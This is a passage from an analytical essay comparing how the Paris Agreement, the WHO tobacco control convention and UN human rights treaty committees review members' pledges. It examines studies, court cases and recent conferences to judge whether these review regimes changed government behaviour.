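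The price of solar panels had fallen by roughly 80 percent in the six years before Paris. Germany had paid generous subsidies for solar power since 2000, and Chinese manufacturers then greatly expanded production. Both happened without a pledge cycle, though Germany had a Kyoto target at the time. The price kept falling after 2015, and Stiell reports that more than 90 percent of new renewable projects now produce electricity more cheaply than fossil-fuel equivalents. A government that wants cheap power will build renewables whether or not it cares about its pledge.

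Using the 2015 projections as a baseline has another problem. Solar and wind have grown faster than the most optimistic forecasts made at the time of Paris, according to UNEP. If forecasters in 2015 underestimated solar power, they also overestimated future warming, and some of the apparent progress since then just corrects their error.

The Agreement may have encouraged clean technology, for instance by convincing investors that demand for clean power would last. National policies matter as well. In *Climate Policies That Achieved Major Emission Reductions*, Stechemesser and colleagues (2024) examined about 1,500 policies in 41 countries and found 63 cases in which emissions dropped sharply after governments acted, usually with several measures at once. This is evidence that domestic policy can work, but it doesn't show how many of those policies governments adopted because of Paris. Researchers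 would normally test this by comparing members with non-members, but before the American exit the only countries outside the Agreement were Iran, Libya and Yemen, which make a very poor control group.

The Agreement seems to have contributed to the improvement before 2021, probably by giving governments a deadline for announcing a policy and a reason to make it look respectable. Nobody has produced a convincing estimate of how much it contributed.

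### Pledge and review in the laboratory

Experiments can provide the comparison group that the real world lacks. In *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) had small groups play a game with real money. Everyone in a group gained if all contributed generously to a common fund, but each person did better by giving less. Countries deciding how much to cut emissions are in roughly the same position.

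The players moved through the same stages as the parties to the Paris Agreement. They settled on a group target, then each announced a personal pledge and decided how much to contribute. Nothing forced them to keep their pledges. In some groups, but not others, the players could also review one another's behaviour.

Review was more likely to raise the group's target and the individual pledges than to raise contributions, and where it raised average contributions, the increase was small. An observer who saw only the targets and pledges would have concluded that review was working well.

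The game's players had no voters, courts or newspapers to answer to, and contributing didn't get cheaper over time. Paris's defenders rely on both domestic pressure and falling costs. The experiment is therefore a fair test of peer pressure between members of a group, but a poor test of whether a pledge gives people inside a country a way to put pressure on their own government.

Tingley and Tomz (2022) tested part of that second mechanism in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance with International Agreements*. In survey experiments on national samples of Americans, they varied how far a country had complied with the Paris Agreement and whether foreign countries criticised it. Foreign criticism increased respondents' support for compliance, so it gave politicians some incentive to keep their promises.

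Shaming worked better against a country that had partly kept its promise than against one that had done nothing, though a partial complier could blunt the criticism by answering back. Criticism from allies was not significantly more effective than criticism from other countries. Democrats responded more than Republicans. Shaming is therefore weakest against a government that ignores its promise altogether and whose supporters don't mind, which is where a treaty without sanctions most depends on shaming. These results are also opinions stated in a survey, and a shift in opinion may never affect votes or policy.

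### The American exits

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The first withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, and President Biden brought the country back in February 2021. President Trump began the second on returning to office. The United Nations' *United States of America* (2025) records that it took effect on 27 January 2026, one year after the notice. A member can easily abandon its pledges without leaving the Agreement, so membership itself evidently carried enough political meaning for an opponent to want to end it.

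This time the United States is also leaving the 1992 convention, an exit that E&E News' *Clock starts ticking for US withdrawal from climate treaty* (2026) calls unprecedented. The United States gave notice on 27 February 2026 and remains a party until 27 February 2027. Only parties to the convention may belong to the Paris Agreement, so after that date a future president would have to rejoin both. Lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's consent from 1992 would still cover a return to the convention.

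Other countries kept submitting pledges after the United States left, and the total kept rising through 2026. At that November's conference, where the United States had no official delegation, visiting American governors and members of Congress promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). The Agreement's low demands make it easy to rejoin. They also allow a large emitter's policy to swing with each election, and the ratchet works poorly when a commitment reverses every four years.

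### Belém and Antalya

The stocktake had called for a move away from fossil fuels, and at COP30 in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, a large group of countries wanted a roadmap for it. Oil producers and others refused, and the final decision left the roadmap out. Brazil took it up as a voluntary project instead. The conference did call for efforts to triple the money for adapting to climate change by 2035.

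COP31, held in the Turkish city of Antalya in November 2026, went worse. Turkey and Australia, which jointly led the talks, proposed an overall political decision called the Antalya pact. The EU, the UK and several vulnerable countries rejected it in the final hours because it made no clear reference to curbing fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026). Many developing countries were unhappy too, mainly about money. Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for insisting on wording that more than 100 developing countries did not support, in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (2026), written for an advocacy network critical of rich countries. Both accounts can be true, since either side could block the text under a consensus rule.

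Countries agreed on 36 agenda items, including adaptation and climate finance, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. But the failures were in the parts of the process meant to tighten commitments. The parties could not agree on guidance about what a pledge should contain, or on the programme meant to speed up emission cuts, and both return to the agenda next year. An early draft of the pact included a request that countries revisit and strengthen their pledges before the next stocktake ends in 2028, but that request also failed.

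Some activity has moved outside the formal talks. About 80 countries at Antalya signed up to a goal of meeting 35 percent of final energy demand with electricity by 2035, and growing coalitions support the fossil-fuel roadmaps. Joining is voluntary, so nobody can veto these initiatives, but the countries that most need to change can stay away.

### Courts and the hardening of Paris

The Paris Agreement has probably had its clearest legal effects in court, where judges have used its goals to determine what governments' existing legal duties require.

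The Dutch case that began this predates the Agreement. The campaign group Urgenda sued the Netherlands for planning to cut emissions too slowly, and in 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered a cut of at least 25 percent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020. The court based its order on the European Convention on Human Rights, which is binding. The 25 percent figure came from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and the court relied on non-binding decisions of the climate COPs as evidence that governments broadly accepted it. The Netherlands narrowly met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions.

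In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court found the country's climate law partly unconstitutional because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. The court used the Paris temperature goal to judge what the constitution required. No international body could enforce that goal, but Germany had already adopted it in a binding statute. Parliament soon raised the 2030 target for emissions cuts from 55 to 65 percent and brought the date for climate neutrality forward from 2050 to 2045.

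Invoking the Paris Agreement in domestic courts doesn't always work. In February 2020 an English appeal court blocked a policy supporting a third runway at Heathrow because ministers had not taken the Agreement into account. The UK Supreme Court reversed the ruling that December, holding that the Agreement did not count as government policy under the planning law. Treaty norms seem to need a domestic rule to take effect in court, and the result depends heavily on which rule is available.

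In a unanimous advisory opinion of 23 July 2025, requested by the UN General Assembly at Vanuatu's urging, the International Court of Justice found that governments are not completely free to choose what they pledge. A pledge must reflect a country's highest possible ambition and be capable of contributing adequately to the temperature goal, which the court took to be 1.5°C. Governments must also make serious efforts to carry out their pledges and regulate the companies under their control. The court held that a general duty to prevent serious harm to the climate binds even countries outside the treaties, so leaving them does not release the United States from this duty.

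On paper, this turns much of Paris's soft content into law. But the opinion is only advisory, and it has had little visible effect on the pledges so far. Around 100 parties submitted theirs after September 2025, and Climate Action Tracker still found no improvement in the outlook. Many of those pledges were probably well advanced by July, so the round due in 2030 will be a better test.

Only one of the well-known cases applied the Paris goals directly to a company. In 2021 a court in The Hague ordered the oil company Shell to cut its emissions, including those from the fuel its customers burn, to 45 percent below 2019 levels by 2030. Shell was not a party to any treaty. The court relied on the duty of care in Dutch civil law and used Paris, among other sources, to decide what that duty required. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell has a duty to limit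 its emissions, but found too little scientific agreement on the percentage by which a single oil company must cut them.

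## The tobacco convention and its conference of the parties

Courts hearing cases about cigarettes have more guidance than the Dutch judges had in the Shell case. The conference of the parties (COP) to the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control has adopted guidelines on matters as specific as the design of cigarette packets. The guidelines are not binding, but governments have used them to defend their laws against legal challenges from tobacco companies. The two best-known studies of the treaty's effect on smoking have conflicting results.

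### Binding duties, loosely worded

Two academics proposed a tobacco treaty in 1993, as McHardy (2021) recounts in *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*. Governments negotiated it from 1999 to 2003, and it entered into force in 2005. It now has 183 parties. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

The convention is binding, but some articles demand much more than others. Within three years of joining, a country must require health warnings on at least 30 percent of the main faces of a packet, and it "should" require 50 percent or more. Within five years, it must ban tobacco advertising, or restrict it if its constitution prevents a full ban. The article on taxes sets no rate, although many researchers consider taxes the most effective way to reduce smoking. Parties only have to consider passing laws on legal liability.

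The COP meets every two years and decides by consensus. Its guidelines explain how to carry out particular articles, and they often go further than the treaty. In 2008, for instance, the COP advised governments to consider plain packaging, which the convention doesn't mention. Under plain packaging, every brand comes in the same drab colour and lettering.

Governments have generally moved faster on articles with guidelines and deadlines, as Chung-Hall, Craig and colleagues (2018) found in *Impact of the WHO FCTC over the first decade*, a review prepared for COP-appointed experts. Smoke-free laws and picture warnings spread quickly, while rules on what goes into a cigarette did not. The guidelines may have helped, but governments also find it easier to agree on guidelines for measures they already want.

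Every two years the parties report on what they have done. In 2025, 129 of the 183 filed a report, according to the convention secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025). At least 79 parties had passed or amended tobacco laws in the previous two years. The COP has no formal procedure for examining the reports, so the secretariat mostly summarises what governments say about themselves.

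The convention has produced only one protocol, on smuggling and other illicit trade. Governments adopted it in 2012, and it has 71 parties, according to the Pan American Health Organization's *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment and liability*. Smuggling costs governments tax revenue, so this was probably one of the easier subjects for a protocol, but more than half of the convention's parties have not joined it.

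### Keeping the industry at a distance

Under Article 5.3, governments must protect their tobacco policies from "commercial and other vested interests of the tobacco industry". Few other treaties treat the industry they regulate as an opponent. The COP's guidelines advise officials to meet tobacco companies only when necessary, to hold those meetings openly and to refuse the industry's contributions. The same advice covers groups that work on the industry's behalf.

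Uganda copied much of this into a law in 2015. British American Tobacco challenged the law, but Uganda's Constitutional Court dismissed the case in 2019. Ugandan officials now have a legal duty to do what the COP had only recommended, which is a clear example of hardening. The norm can also work without a law. Philip Morris International gave the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World $80 million a year, but, by McHardy's account, nearly all governments and international organisations refused to deal with it.

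Most countries have done less than Uganda. In 2025, 44 percent of the reporting parties had rules limiting officials' contact with the industry, and only a quarter reported significant recent progress on Article 5.3. The article is also hard to apply where the government owns the industry, as in China, which has about a third of the world's smokers and where state-owned companies make most of the cigarettes sold.

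A finance ministry can raise the tax on cigarettes without a manufacturer's help. The ozone treaty's technology panel, by contrast, relied on engineers from the regulated companies, because few other people knew how quickly a factory could switch to another chemical. Regulators lose little by excluding an industry when independent researchers already know what works. That may not be true of AI, where regulators get much of their information from the companies.

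### Guidelines in court

In 2009 Uruguay ordered health warnings to cover 80 percent of each cigarette packet and limited every brand to a single version, so a company could no longer sell a "light" or "gold" variety alongside the original. Philip Morris brought a claim in 2010 under an investment treaty between Switzerland and Uruguay. The tribunal rejected it in July 2016. According to McHardy, the arbitrators relied on the convention and the COP's guidelines as both legal authority and a summary of the evidence.

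The tribunal had to decide whether Uruguay's rules were reasonable. The arbitrators accepted that a small country, which can't easily run its own trials of packet designs, could rely on the international work done under the convention. One of the three arbitrators, Gary Born, disagreed about the single-version rule, partly because the convention neither required nor contemplated it. The guidelines therefore helped Uruguay most on the warnings, which they covered directly.

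Australia became the first country to require plain packaging, in December 2012, and defeated three legal challenges to it. The guidelines had little to do with two of those wins. The High Court rejected the companies' constitutional claim because the government had not acquired their property. An investment tribunal dismissed Philip Morris's claim because the company had restructured itself to gain a treaty's protection when the dispute was already foreseeable.

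In the third case, four countries challenged Australia's plain packaging rules at the World Trade Organization (WTO). A panel ruled for Australia in 2018, and the WTO's appeal body upheld the result in 2020. The panel gave the COP's guidelines some weight as support for plain packaging, but did not accept them as an official international standard, a status that would have created a legal presumption in Australia's favour. A COP's guideline can therefore be good evidence in a legal dispute while having less legal status than a standard.

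In the tobacco cases, governments that already wanted to act used the guidelines to protect themselves from companies, whereas campaigners in the Dutch and German climate cases used international goals to make reluctant governments do more. Protection matters because the threat of a lawsuit can stop a law. New Zealand delayed its own plain packaging for several years to see what happened to Australia, then went ahead. More recent adopters include Côte d'Ivoire, Georgia, Laos and Oman. Packaging rules show something close to a ratchet effect, probably helped by the COP's advice and Australia's willingness to go first and pay the legal costs.

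### Did smoking fall faster?

Cigarette consumption per adult was already falling worldwide before the convention existed. Nearly every country joined, so comparing members with non-members is of little use. Researchers have instead compared smoking after the treaty with what would be expected from earlier trends, to see whether the decline sped up.

Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption*, collected national figures from 1970 to 2015 for 71 countries, which account for over 95 percent of the world's cigarette consumption. They tested whether year-to-year changes in consumption shifted after governments adopted the treaty in 2003. They also forecast how much people would have smoked after 2003, assuming that a country's economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development continued to affect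 smoking as before.

Neither method detected any acceleration in the global decline. By 2008 the average adult was smoking 150 more cigarettes a year than forecast, but the gap would have had to reach 364 to fall outside the model's 95 percent range. The result was the same when the researchers measured the treaty's effect from the start of negotiations in 1999 or from the year each country ratified it.

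The global figure combines opposite results for richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries, including non-smokers, were smoking an average of over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast, or about fifty packets. Those in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. This difference between income groups appeared only with the forecasting method. The first method found no significant change for high-income countries as a group, but found a faster decline in Europe.

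Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the European Union may explain part of the European decline, because it required strict tobacco laws from countries that wanted to join. Those rules were binding, and membership was a large reward. Rising incomes made cigarettes more affordable in Asia. The researchers also suggest that tobacco companies may have moved their marketing to countries with weaker laws, in which case the treaty may have increased smoking there.

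Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) reached a more favourable result in *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention for Tobacco Control*. Their main analysis compares the ten years before and after ratification in 170 countries other than China. They looked at smokers under 25, because most lifelong smokers start by that age, and at how many people aged 45 to 59 had quit.

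Ten years after ratification, there were 24 million (15.5 percent) fewer smokers under 25 than projected from the earlier trend, but this estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent interval of 0.4 million to 47.6 million. The share of young people who smoked was 7.5 percent below its projected level, with a much narrower interval of 4.5 to 10.6 percent. About 2 million more people in the older group had quit.

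Between 2008 and 2012, tax as a share of the price of the best-selling brand rose by at least 10 percentage points in 23 countries. These countries had 28 percent fewer young smokers than projected, compared with 11.5 percent fewer in the countries with smaller tax rises or none. Paraje and colleagues estimate that if every country had matched these 23 countries, there would have been 44 million fewer young smokers instead of 24 million.

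| | Hoffman and colleagues | Paraje and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 71, including China | 170, without China |
| Outcome | Cigarettes smoked per adult | Smokers under 25, and quitting at ages 45–59 |
| Data | National figures on production, trade and sales, with other sources | Surveys, with a model filling the gaps |
| Main starting date | Adoption of the treaty in 2003 | Each country's own ratification |
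| Global result | No detectable acceleration | 24 million fewer young smokers after ten years |
| High-income countries | Over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than forecast | Youth smoking still fell, but more slowly than before |
| Poorer countries | Over 500 more cigarettes a year than forecast | Largest falls in low-income countries |

### Why the two studies disagree

Paraje and colleagues criticise the earlier study by Hoffman and colleagues for starting in 2003, when only five countries had ratified, and for using a baseline that reaches back to 1970. The starting date probably isn't the main reason for the disagreement, because Hoffman and colleagues got the same result when they used each country's ratification date. Youth smoking in China rose after ratification, so leaving China out makes the treaty look better, but this can't fully explain the disagreement either, because removing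 China from the earlier study did not change the global finding.

The choice of outcome matters more. A reduction of 24 million is about 2 percent of the world's 1.1 billion smokers, and young people who have just started tend to smoke less than their parents. An effect of that size could be real without showing up in global cigarette consumption, so both global results could be right.

The studies also used different data. Hoffman and colleagues compiled their own figures because the existing global estimates came from models that smoothed out the sudden changes these methods look for. Paraje and colleagues used smoothed estimates, though they found similar results in the 65 countries with the most surveys. Smoothing is more likely to hide a sudden effect than to create a false one, but where a country has few surveys, the estimate partly reflects the model's assumptions. The figure of 24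 million also depends on fitting a curve to the ten years before ratification and extending it for another ten, and a small change in the curve can make a large difference by the end.

The results for rich and poor countries are harder to reconcile. In the earlier study, rich countries improved and poorer ones got worse. In the later one, the number of young smokers in low-income countries was 55 percent below the projection, while the decline in youth smoking slowed in high-income countries. Perhaps fewer teenagers in poor countries took up smoking while existing smokers, with more money to spend, bought more cigarettes. That would fit both sets of figures, but neither study tested it. The low-income group also had only 9 million of the 153 million young smokers at ratification, so its 55 percent difference has little effect on the global total.

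### The treaty and the policies it recommends

Higher taxes, smoke-free laws and advertising bans reduce smoking, and Chung-Hall and colleagues list dozens of studies that support this. But a government can adopt all three without a treaty, so the treaty's effect depends on how many governments adopted them, or adopted them sooner, because of it.

Hoffman and colleagues' result is evidence against a large global effect from the treaty, but not against the policies, which many countries adopted only partly or did not enforce. Paraje and colleagues show that youth smoking fell faster from about the time countries ratified. But a government may ratify because it already plans to act, which is the selection problem von Stein found with the IMF's promise on payments. The tax comparison is better evidence about taxes than about the treaty, since the convention sets no tax rate and most parties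 did not raise their taxes by much.

In *Accelerated Adoption of Smoke-Free Laws*, Uang, Hiilamo and Glantz (2016) found that countries became more likely to pass smoke-free laws after ratifying the convention, but that the effect halved every three to four years. The selection problem applies here too. Still, this pattern is roughly what one would expect if joining the treaty put tobacco on a government's agenda for a while. On this evidence, the convention probably led some countries to pass some laws sooner, and any reduction in smoking worldwide was too small or too uneven to show up clearly.

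### COP11 in Geneva

The COP held its eleventh meeting (COP11) in November 2025, with 160 parties present. It adopted 14 decisions, listed on the convention's page *Decisions* (2025), but nine dealt with the conference's own business, such as its agenda, budget and officers.

The decision *Implementation of Article 19 of the WHO FCTC on Liability* (2025) "invites" governments to consider an expert group's options for holding the industry liable, "as appropriate in their national context". It gives firmer instructions to the secretariat, which must write a self-assessment tool for governments and a report on liability measures that don't require going to court. The secretariat must also ask the WHO to work out ways of recovering costs from the industry, such as levies.

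Another decision, *Forward-looking tobacco control measures* (2025), only invites governments "to note" a list of voluntary measures that go beyond the convention. Some countries were already well ahead of the COP. A Maldives law denying tobacco to anyone born in 2007 or later had taken effect three weeks earlier, and the British government had introduced a similar bill. New Zealand passed a similar law in 2022, but a new government repealed it in 2024 before the sales ban began. The COP did not start this trend, and its decision would not prevent another repeal.

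Sassmannshausen (2025) reports in *'Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference' Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, a Health Policy Watch article, that a proposal to ban plastic cigarette filters failed. A proposal on disclosing what tobacco products contain also failed, and delegates settled for informal consultations instead of a formal working group. The COP merely invited governments to consider regulating product components that cause pollution.

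The sharpest dispute was about e-cigarettes, heated tobacco and other new products. Brazil proposed a text encouraging further measures against nicotine addiction. Saint Kitts and Nevis offered a rival draft closer to the industry's position, and a campaign group gave the country a "Dirty Ashtray Award" for it. The committee did not open this item until Friday, the day before the conference ended, according to the COP's *Journal No. 6* (2025). Delegates could not reach consensus and postponed the issue to the next conference, in Armenia in 2027.

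Health campaigners blamed the industry. Gan Quan of the health organisation Vital Strategies told Sassmannshausen that the make-up of the delegations was "a bit out of control". Before the meeting, the acting head of the secretariat had accused the industry of "outright attempts to manipulate delegations", according to the trade magazine Tobacco Reporter (*WHO Secretariat Accuses Tobacco Industry of Interference*). Cruz (2025) reported that the Philippines sent a delegation dominated by industry-friendly officials, despite appeals from former cabinet members (*'Tobacco industry-friendly' officials dominate PH delegation to Geneva conference*). Article 5.3 does little to stop this, because each government chooses its own delegates.

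Supporters of harm reduction, by contrast, see the rival draft as a legitimate proposal from a sovereign government and the deadlock as a real disagreement about policy. They argue that e-cigarettes and heated tobacco are much less dangerous than cigarettes, and that restricting them keeps adult smokers from switching. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance, a group aligned with the industry, held a rival conference in Geneva called "Good COP 2.0", where it accused the WHO of following ideology and ignoring the evidence for alternative products. A briefing published before the meeting, GSTHR's *Tobacco harm reduction and the FCTC*, questioned how the COP works and whether the convention is meeting its objectives. The briefing's publisher has received money from the foundation that Philip Morris funded.

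The argument can be right even though the industry has an interest in it. Reviewers for Cochrane, an independent network that pools medical trials, have found strong evidence that nicotine e-cigarettes help more smokers quit than patches or gum do. Campaigners answer that companies market these products to teenagers who have never smoked, and that the same companies once sold "light" cigarettes as a safer choice. Both concerns can be valid, but a rule that keeps the industry out can make it harder to hear the parts of its case that independent research supports. Tobacco companies now say they have a substitute to sell, as the CFC makers did, but they still sell the original product, and many governments don't trust them.

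It is hard to tell how much the lobbying changed the outcome, because countries that grow tobacco or own cigarette companies have their own reasons to block a text.

### The peer review that never started

The COP has tried for more than a decade to set up a way to examine what the parties do, as the secretariat recounts in *Voluntary Implementation Peer Review and Support Mechanism* (2025). In 2016 an expert group proposed a committee of up to 15 independent experts, which would review about half of the parties' reports between one COP and the next and make non-binding recommendations. Many governments objected, some because the committee's members would not be government representatives. In 2018 the COP agreed to a trial on condition that participation was voluntary. Twenty-five countries applied, and the secretariat chose twelve.

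Governments finally adopted a weaker version in 2024. Countries would review each other's documents remotely, without visits or money from the secretariat, and would not have to publish the findings. The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control, a coalition of campaign groups, had opposed the plan in *Implementation Review Support Mechanism* (2024) as "merely a virtual desktop review".

In September 2024 the secretariat asked for volunteers for a peer review, and four countries replied. One had misunderstood the invitation and withdrew. Two more withdrew after learning the details, because so few countries were taking part and they were neighbours who already talked to each other. This left only one country, fewer than the minimum of two that a peer review needs.

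The secretariat then suggested either making review compulsory for everyone or dropping the scheme. The Global Alliance for Tobacco Control also wanted it dropped and asked governments to reconsider a mandatory review. None of COP11's 14 decisions concerned the scheme. The concessions that made it acceptable had also removed most of the reasons to join. Countries that wanted help could get more from the secretariat's existing needs assessments, which include a visit, and any country could avoid scrutiny by not volunteering.

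## Human rights committees and periodic review

Human rights treaties have long had a regular review of what each member does, which the tobacco conference could not get started. In January 1970 Niger sent the first report to the UN's committee on racial discrimination. A committee of experts now monitors each of the nine main UN human rights treaties, which cover subjects such as torture and women's rights. The committees can question a government and publish advice, but they cannot punish it. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether these reviews change how governments behave.

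### Two kinds of review

Each committee has 10 to 23 unpaid members, whom the treaty's member states elect for four-year terms. Under most of the treaties, governments have a binding duty to report to the committee every two to five years. The committee then publishes "concluding observations", which list what the country should change. Most lawyers consider these non-binding.

*The Proof is in the Process* (Creamer and Simmons, 2020) describes how long the committees took to start judging individual countries. In 1980 the members of the Human Rights Committee, which oversees the treaty on civil and political rights, debated whether they could comment on individual countries. East Germany objected that this would interfere in states' internal affairs, and a Soviet-led bloc prevented the committees from passing judgment on particular countries throughout the 1980s. They began to do so regularly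 only after the Cold War. This shows that a review procedure can become stricter without any amendment to its treaty, although in this case it took a major change in world politics.

In 2006 the UN General Assembly created the Human Rights Council, which consists of 47 governments, and told it to review every UN member. This process, the Universal Periodic Review, does not depend on any treaty, so a country cannot avoid it by declining to ratify one.

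| | Treaty committees | Universal Periodic Review |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | Independent experts | Other governments |
| Countries covered | Members of the treaty | All UN members |
| Subject | One treaty | Any human rights issue |
| Usual interval | Two to five years on paper, often longer | About four and a half years |
| Result | Concluding observations | Recommendations that the country can accept or reject |

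The country under review presents its own report. The Council also has a summary of UN findings and a summary of submissions from outside groups. Any UN member may then ask questions and make recommendations. At the next review, the country has to show what it did about the recommendations it accepted.

Governments undergoing the Universal Periodic Review have sometimes filled the speakers' list with friendly states. In *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review*, Cox (2019) tested whether this makes the reviews meaningless by comparing the recommendations from the whole first round and 126 reviews in the second with independent ratings of each country's record. Countries with worse records on civil and political rights generally received more recommendations, whatever their region, so the friendly speakers had not drowned out the criticism. Cox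 did not test whether the recommendations led to any improvement.

Politics may help periodic review a little. Cox cites work by Rochelle Terman and Erik Voeten, who found that governments criticize their strategic partners less harshly but are also more willing to accept recommendations from them. An expert committee can be blunter, but its members can't draw on an alliance or trade relationship with the government under review.

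### One reporting cycle

Under the 1984 Convention Against Torture, a government must report within a year of joining and then every four years. Officials describe the country's laws, its prison conditions and what happened to complaints of abuse. Many committees now send governments a list of questions first and accept the answers as the report, which saves work and makes it harder for governments to pad it with irrelevant legislation.

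Non-governmental groups can send the committee their own accounts, known as shadow reports. For example, a local foundation for victims of violence responded to Ecuador's 2009 report with an account of ill-treatment in detention that did not match the government's, and the committee included the discrepancies in its conclusions. Between 2007 and 2014, the committee typically received more than five shadow reports for each government report.

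The government then sends a delegation to Geneva for two or three sessions of three hours each. Committee members ask about missing information, contradictions and earlier recommendations that the government has ignored. The committee issues its concluding observations afterward, and the government is supposed to respond to them in its next report.

Chile shows how slowly this can work. In May 2009 the committee asked it to bring its legal definition of torture into line with the treaty's, as Chilean campaign groups had also urged. President Michelle Bachelet proposed a bill in September 2009, citing the recommendation, but it never left the lower house. Ten left-wing deputies introduced another bill in 2014, also citing the committee. It became law in November 2016, after Congress dropped an article that would have ruled out amnesties, pardons and statutes of limitations for torture.

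The committee got the definition it wanted after seven and a half years, but not the end to amnesties. Chile might have changed the definition anyway, since local groups were already asking for the change. The recommendation gave sympathetic politicians something authoritative to cite, and they were still citing it five years later in connection with a different bill.

### Treaties that seemed to do harm

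The first large statistical studies were discouraging. In *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002), the legal scholar Oona Hathaway used data on 166 countries over nearly forty years to compare those that had ratified human rights treaties with those that had not. The data covered torture, genocide, fair trials, civil liberties and women's representation in politics, and she controlled for other likely influences. Breaches were common, and ratification was often associated with worse conduct than expected. It was sometimes associated with better conduct, but only among full democracies. Hathaway suggested that governments get credit for signing, which relieves the pressure on them to change.

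Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui reached a similar result in *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (2005). They studied about 150 countries from 1976 to 1999, using a scale of government repression that covers killings, disappearances, torture and political imprisonment. Joining more of the main treaties did not reduce repression and was sometimes associated with an increase. However, countries with closer links to international non-governmental organisations were less repressive. They called this a "paradox of empty promises", in which governments sign for show but activists can then hold them to what they signed.

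Both studies tested the effect of joining a treaty, not the effect of being examined by a committee. They are also open to the selection problem, since a government may sign because its record is getting worse and it wants to quiet its critics.

Christopher Fariss raised a more basic objection in *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014). Researchers had built most of the ratings from annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, and Fariss argued that the people writing those reports had become stricter. They had better sources than in the 1970s, looked in more places and objected to abuses their predecessors had passed over. A police force that beat suspects just as often in 2010 as in 1980 could therefore get a worse rating in 2010. Because countries joined treaties over the same decades, the treaties would appear to do harm.

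Fariss built a statistical model that allows the standard used in the annual reports to change over time. The model uses records of mass killings and similar events as a fixed baseline, because researchers revise those records as new evidence appears. The resulting scores indicate that human rights have improved since the 1980s and that membership of the torture convention is correlated with better conduct rather than worse.

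Fariss's correction has its own weakness. In *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018), David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov replaced the model's data on torture, political imprisonment and other lesser abuses with random numbers, and got the same upward trend. The trend came from the decline in mass killing. When they changed the model so that every kind of abuse could carry similar weight, the improvement disappeared. Fariss is probably right that the standard of reporting rose, which makes Hathaway's negative results look much less secure. But a fall in mass killing is poor evidence about how police treat detainees, and later research on the torture committee relies on Fariss's scores.

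### The effect of coming back

After debating the effects of joining a treaty in the dispute over the IMF's payments rules, Simmons worked with Creamer on the effects of the reviews that follow. *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (Creamer and Simmons 2018) examined countries' histories of reporting to the committee on discrimination against women and found that reporting and review had a statistically significant positive effect on women's rights. According to a University of Pennsylvania summary, *Assessing International Progress on Women's Rights*, Creamer and Simmons read all 621 reports that governments submitted between 1982 and 2014, and scored how candidly governments admitted shortcomings and how well they answered the committee's earlier criticism in each report.

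Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?*, applied a similar approach to torture, which is a harder test because it happens in secret and often without orders from the top. They used data from 1988 to 2014 on 154 members of the torture convention, 53 of which had completed at least three cycles of reporting and review. They measured outcomes using Fariss's score two years after a review. The score covers killings, disappearances and arbitrary detention as well as torture.

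The effects of repeated reviews are hard to study. For example, a review might lead a country to set up a human rights commission, which then makes the country more likely to report next time. Controlling for the commission removes part of the first review's effect from the estimate, but a researcher who ignores it may attribute the commission's effect to the second review.

To get around this, Creamer and Simmons first estimated how likely each country was to undergo a review in each year, given its wealth, population, political system, past conduct and earlier reviews. They then gave more weight to countries whose history of reviews was unlikely given those factors. A poor country with few officials that repeatedly attends reviews in Geneva is a better test of what review does than a rich country that would have attended anyway.

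The score is measured in standard deviations, with zero as the average for all countries and years. A review in a given year had an estimated effect of 0.150 on the score, which was barely distinguishable from zero and, in some versions of the analysis, not distinguishable at all. One additional review in a country's history had a larger and clearer estimated effect of 0.235. For comparison, Argentina's score rose by 0.267 between 2004 and 2005, when President Néstor Kirchner was purging the military and police leadership, and Ukraine's rose by 0.185 after the Orange Revolution.

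The researchers attribute the build-up to each round making the next one more specific. A committee that has already asked for better prison monitoring can ask next time why a particular register does not exist. Local groups learn how the process works, and a government that has promised something in public finds it more awkward to make the same promise again.

Creamer and Simmons call the effect modest, but it looks rather large for a few days of meetings in Geneva. If each additional review adds as much as the last, three reviews would add about 0.7 to a country's score, several times what Ukraine gained from a revolution. Either the process is surprisingly powerful or the estimate includes other improvements in the countries that kept returning for review.

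### Were the reporting countries already different?

The data do not fit the simplest form of this worry, that countries that report had better records to begin with. Members of the torture convention that had never reported by 2014 started with better scores than the rest, but the reporting countries later overtook them. Governments with good records also do not report more often. Autocracies do report, though they often whitewash their records. New democracies are much less likely to report, but their reports tend to be unusually frank.

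Countries are more likely to report if they are richer, have a national human rights institution, let individuals complain to the committee or have neighbours that report. The study adjusts for these differences but can't adjust for unmeasured ones, such as having a justice minister who wants reform and uses the report to get it.

Creamer and Simmons tested how large such a hidden difference would have to be to upset their result. The effect of an additional review stops being significant at the 5 percent level once the reviewed countries' hidden advantage reaches about 0.1 on the same scale. This is less than half of the estimated effect, so the result has a modest margin. They consider a difference that large unlikely.

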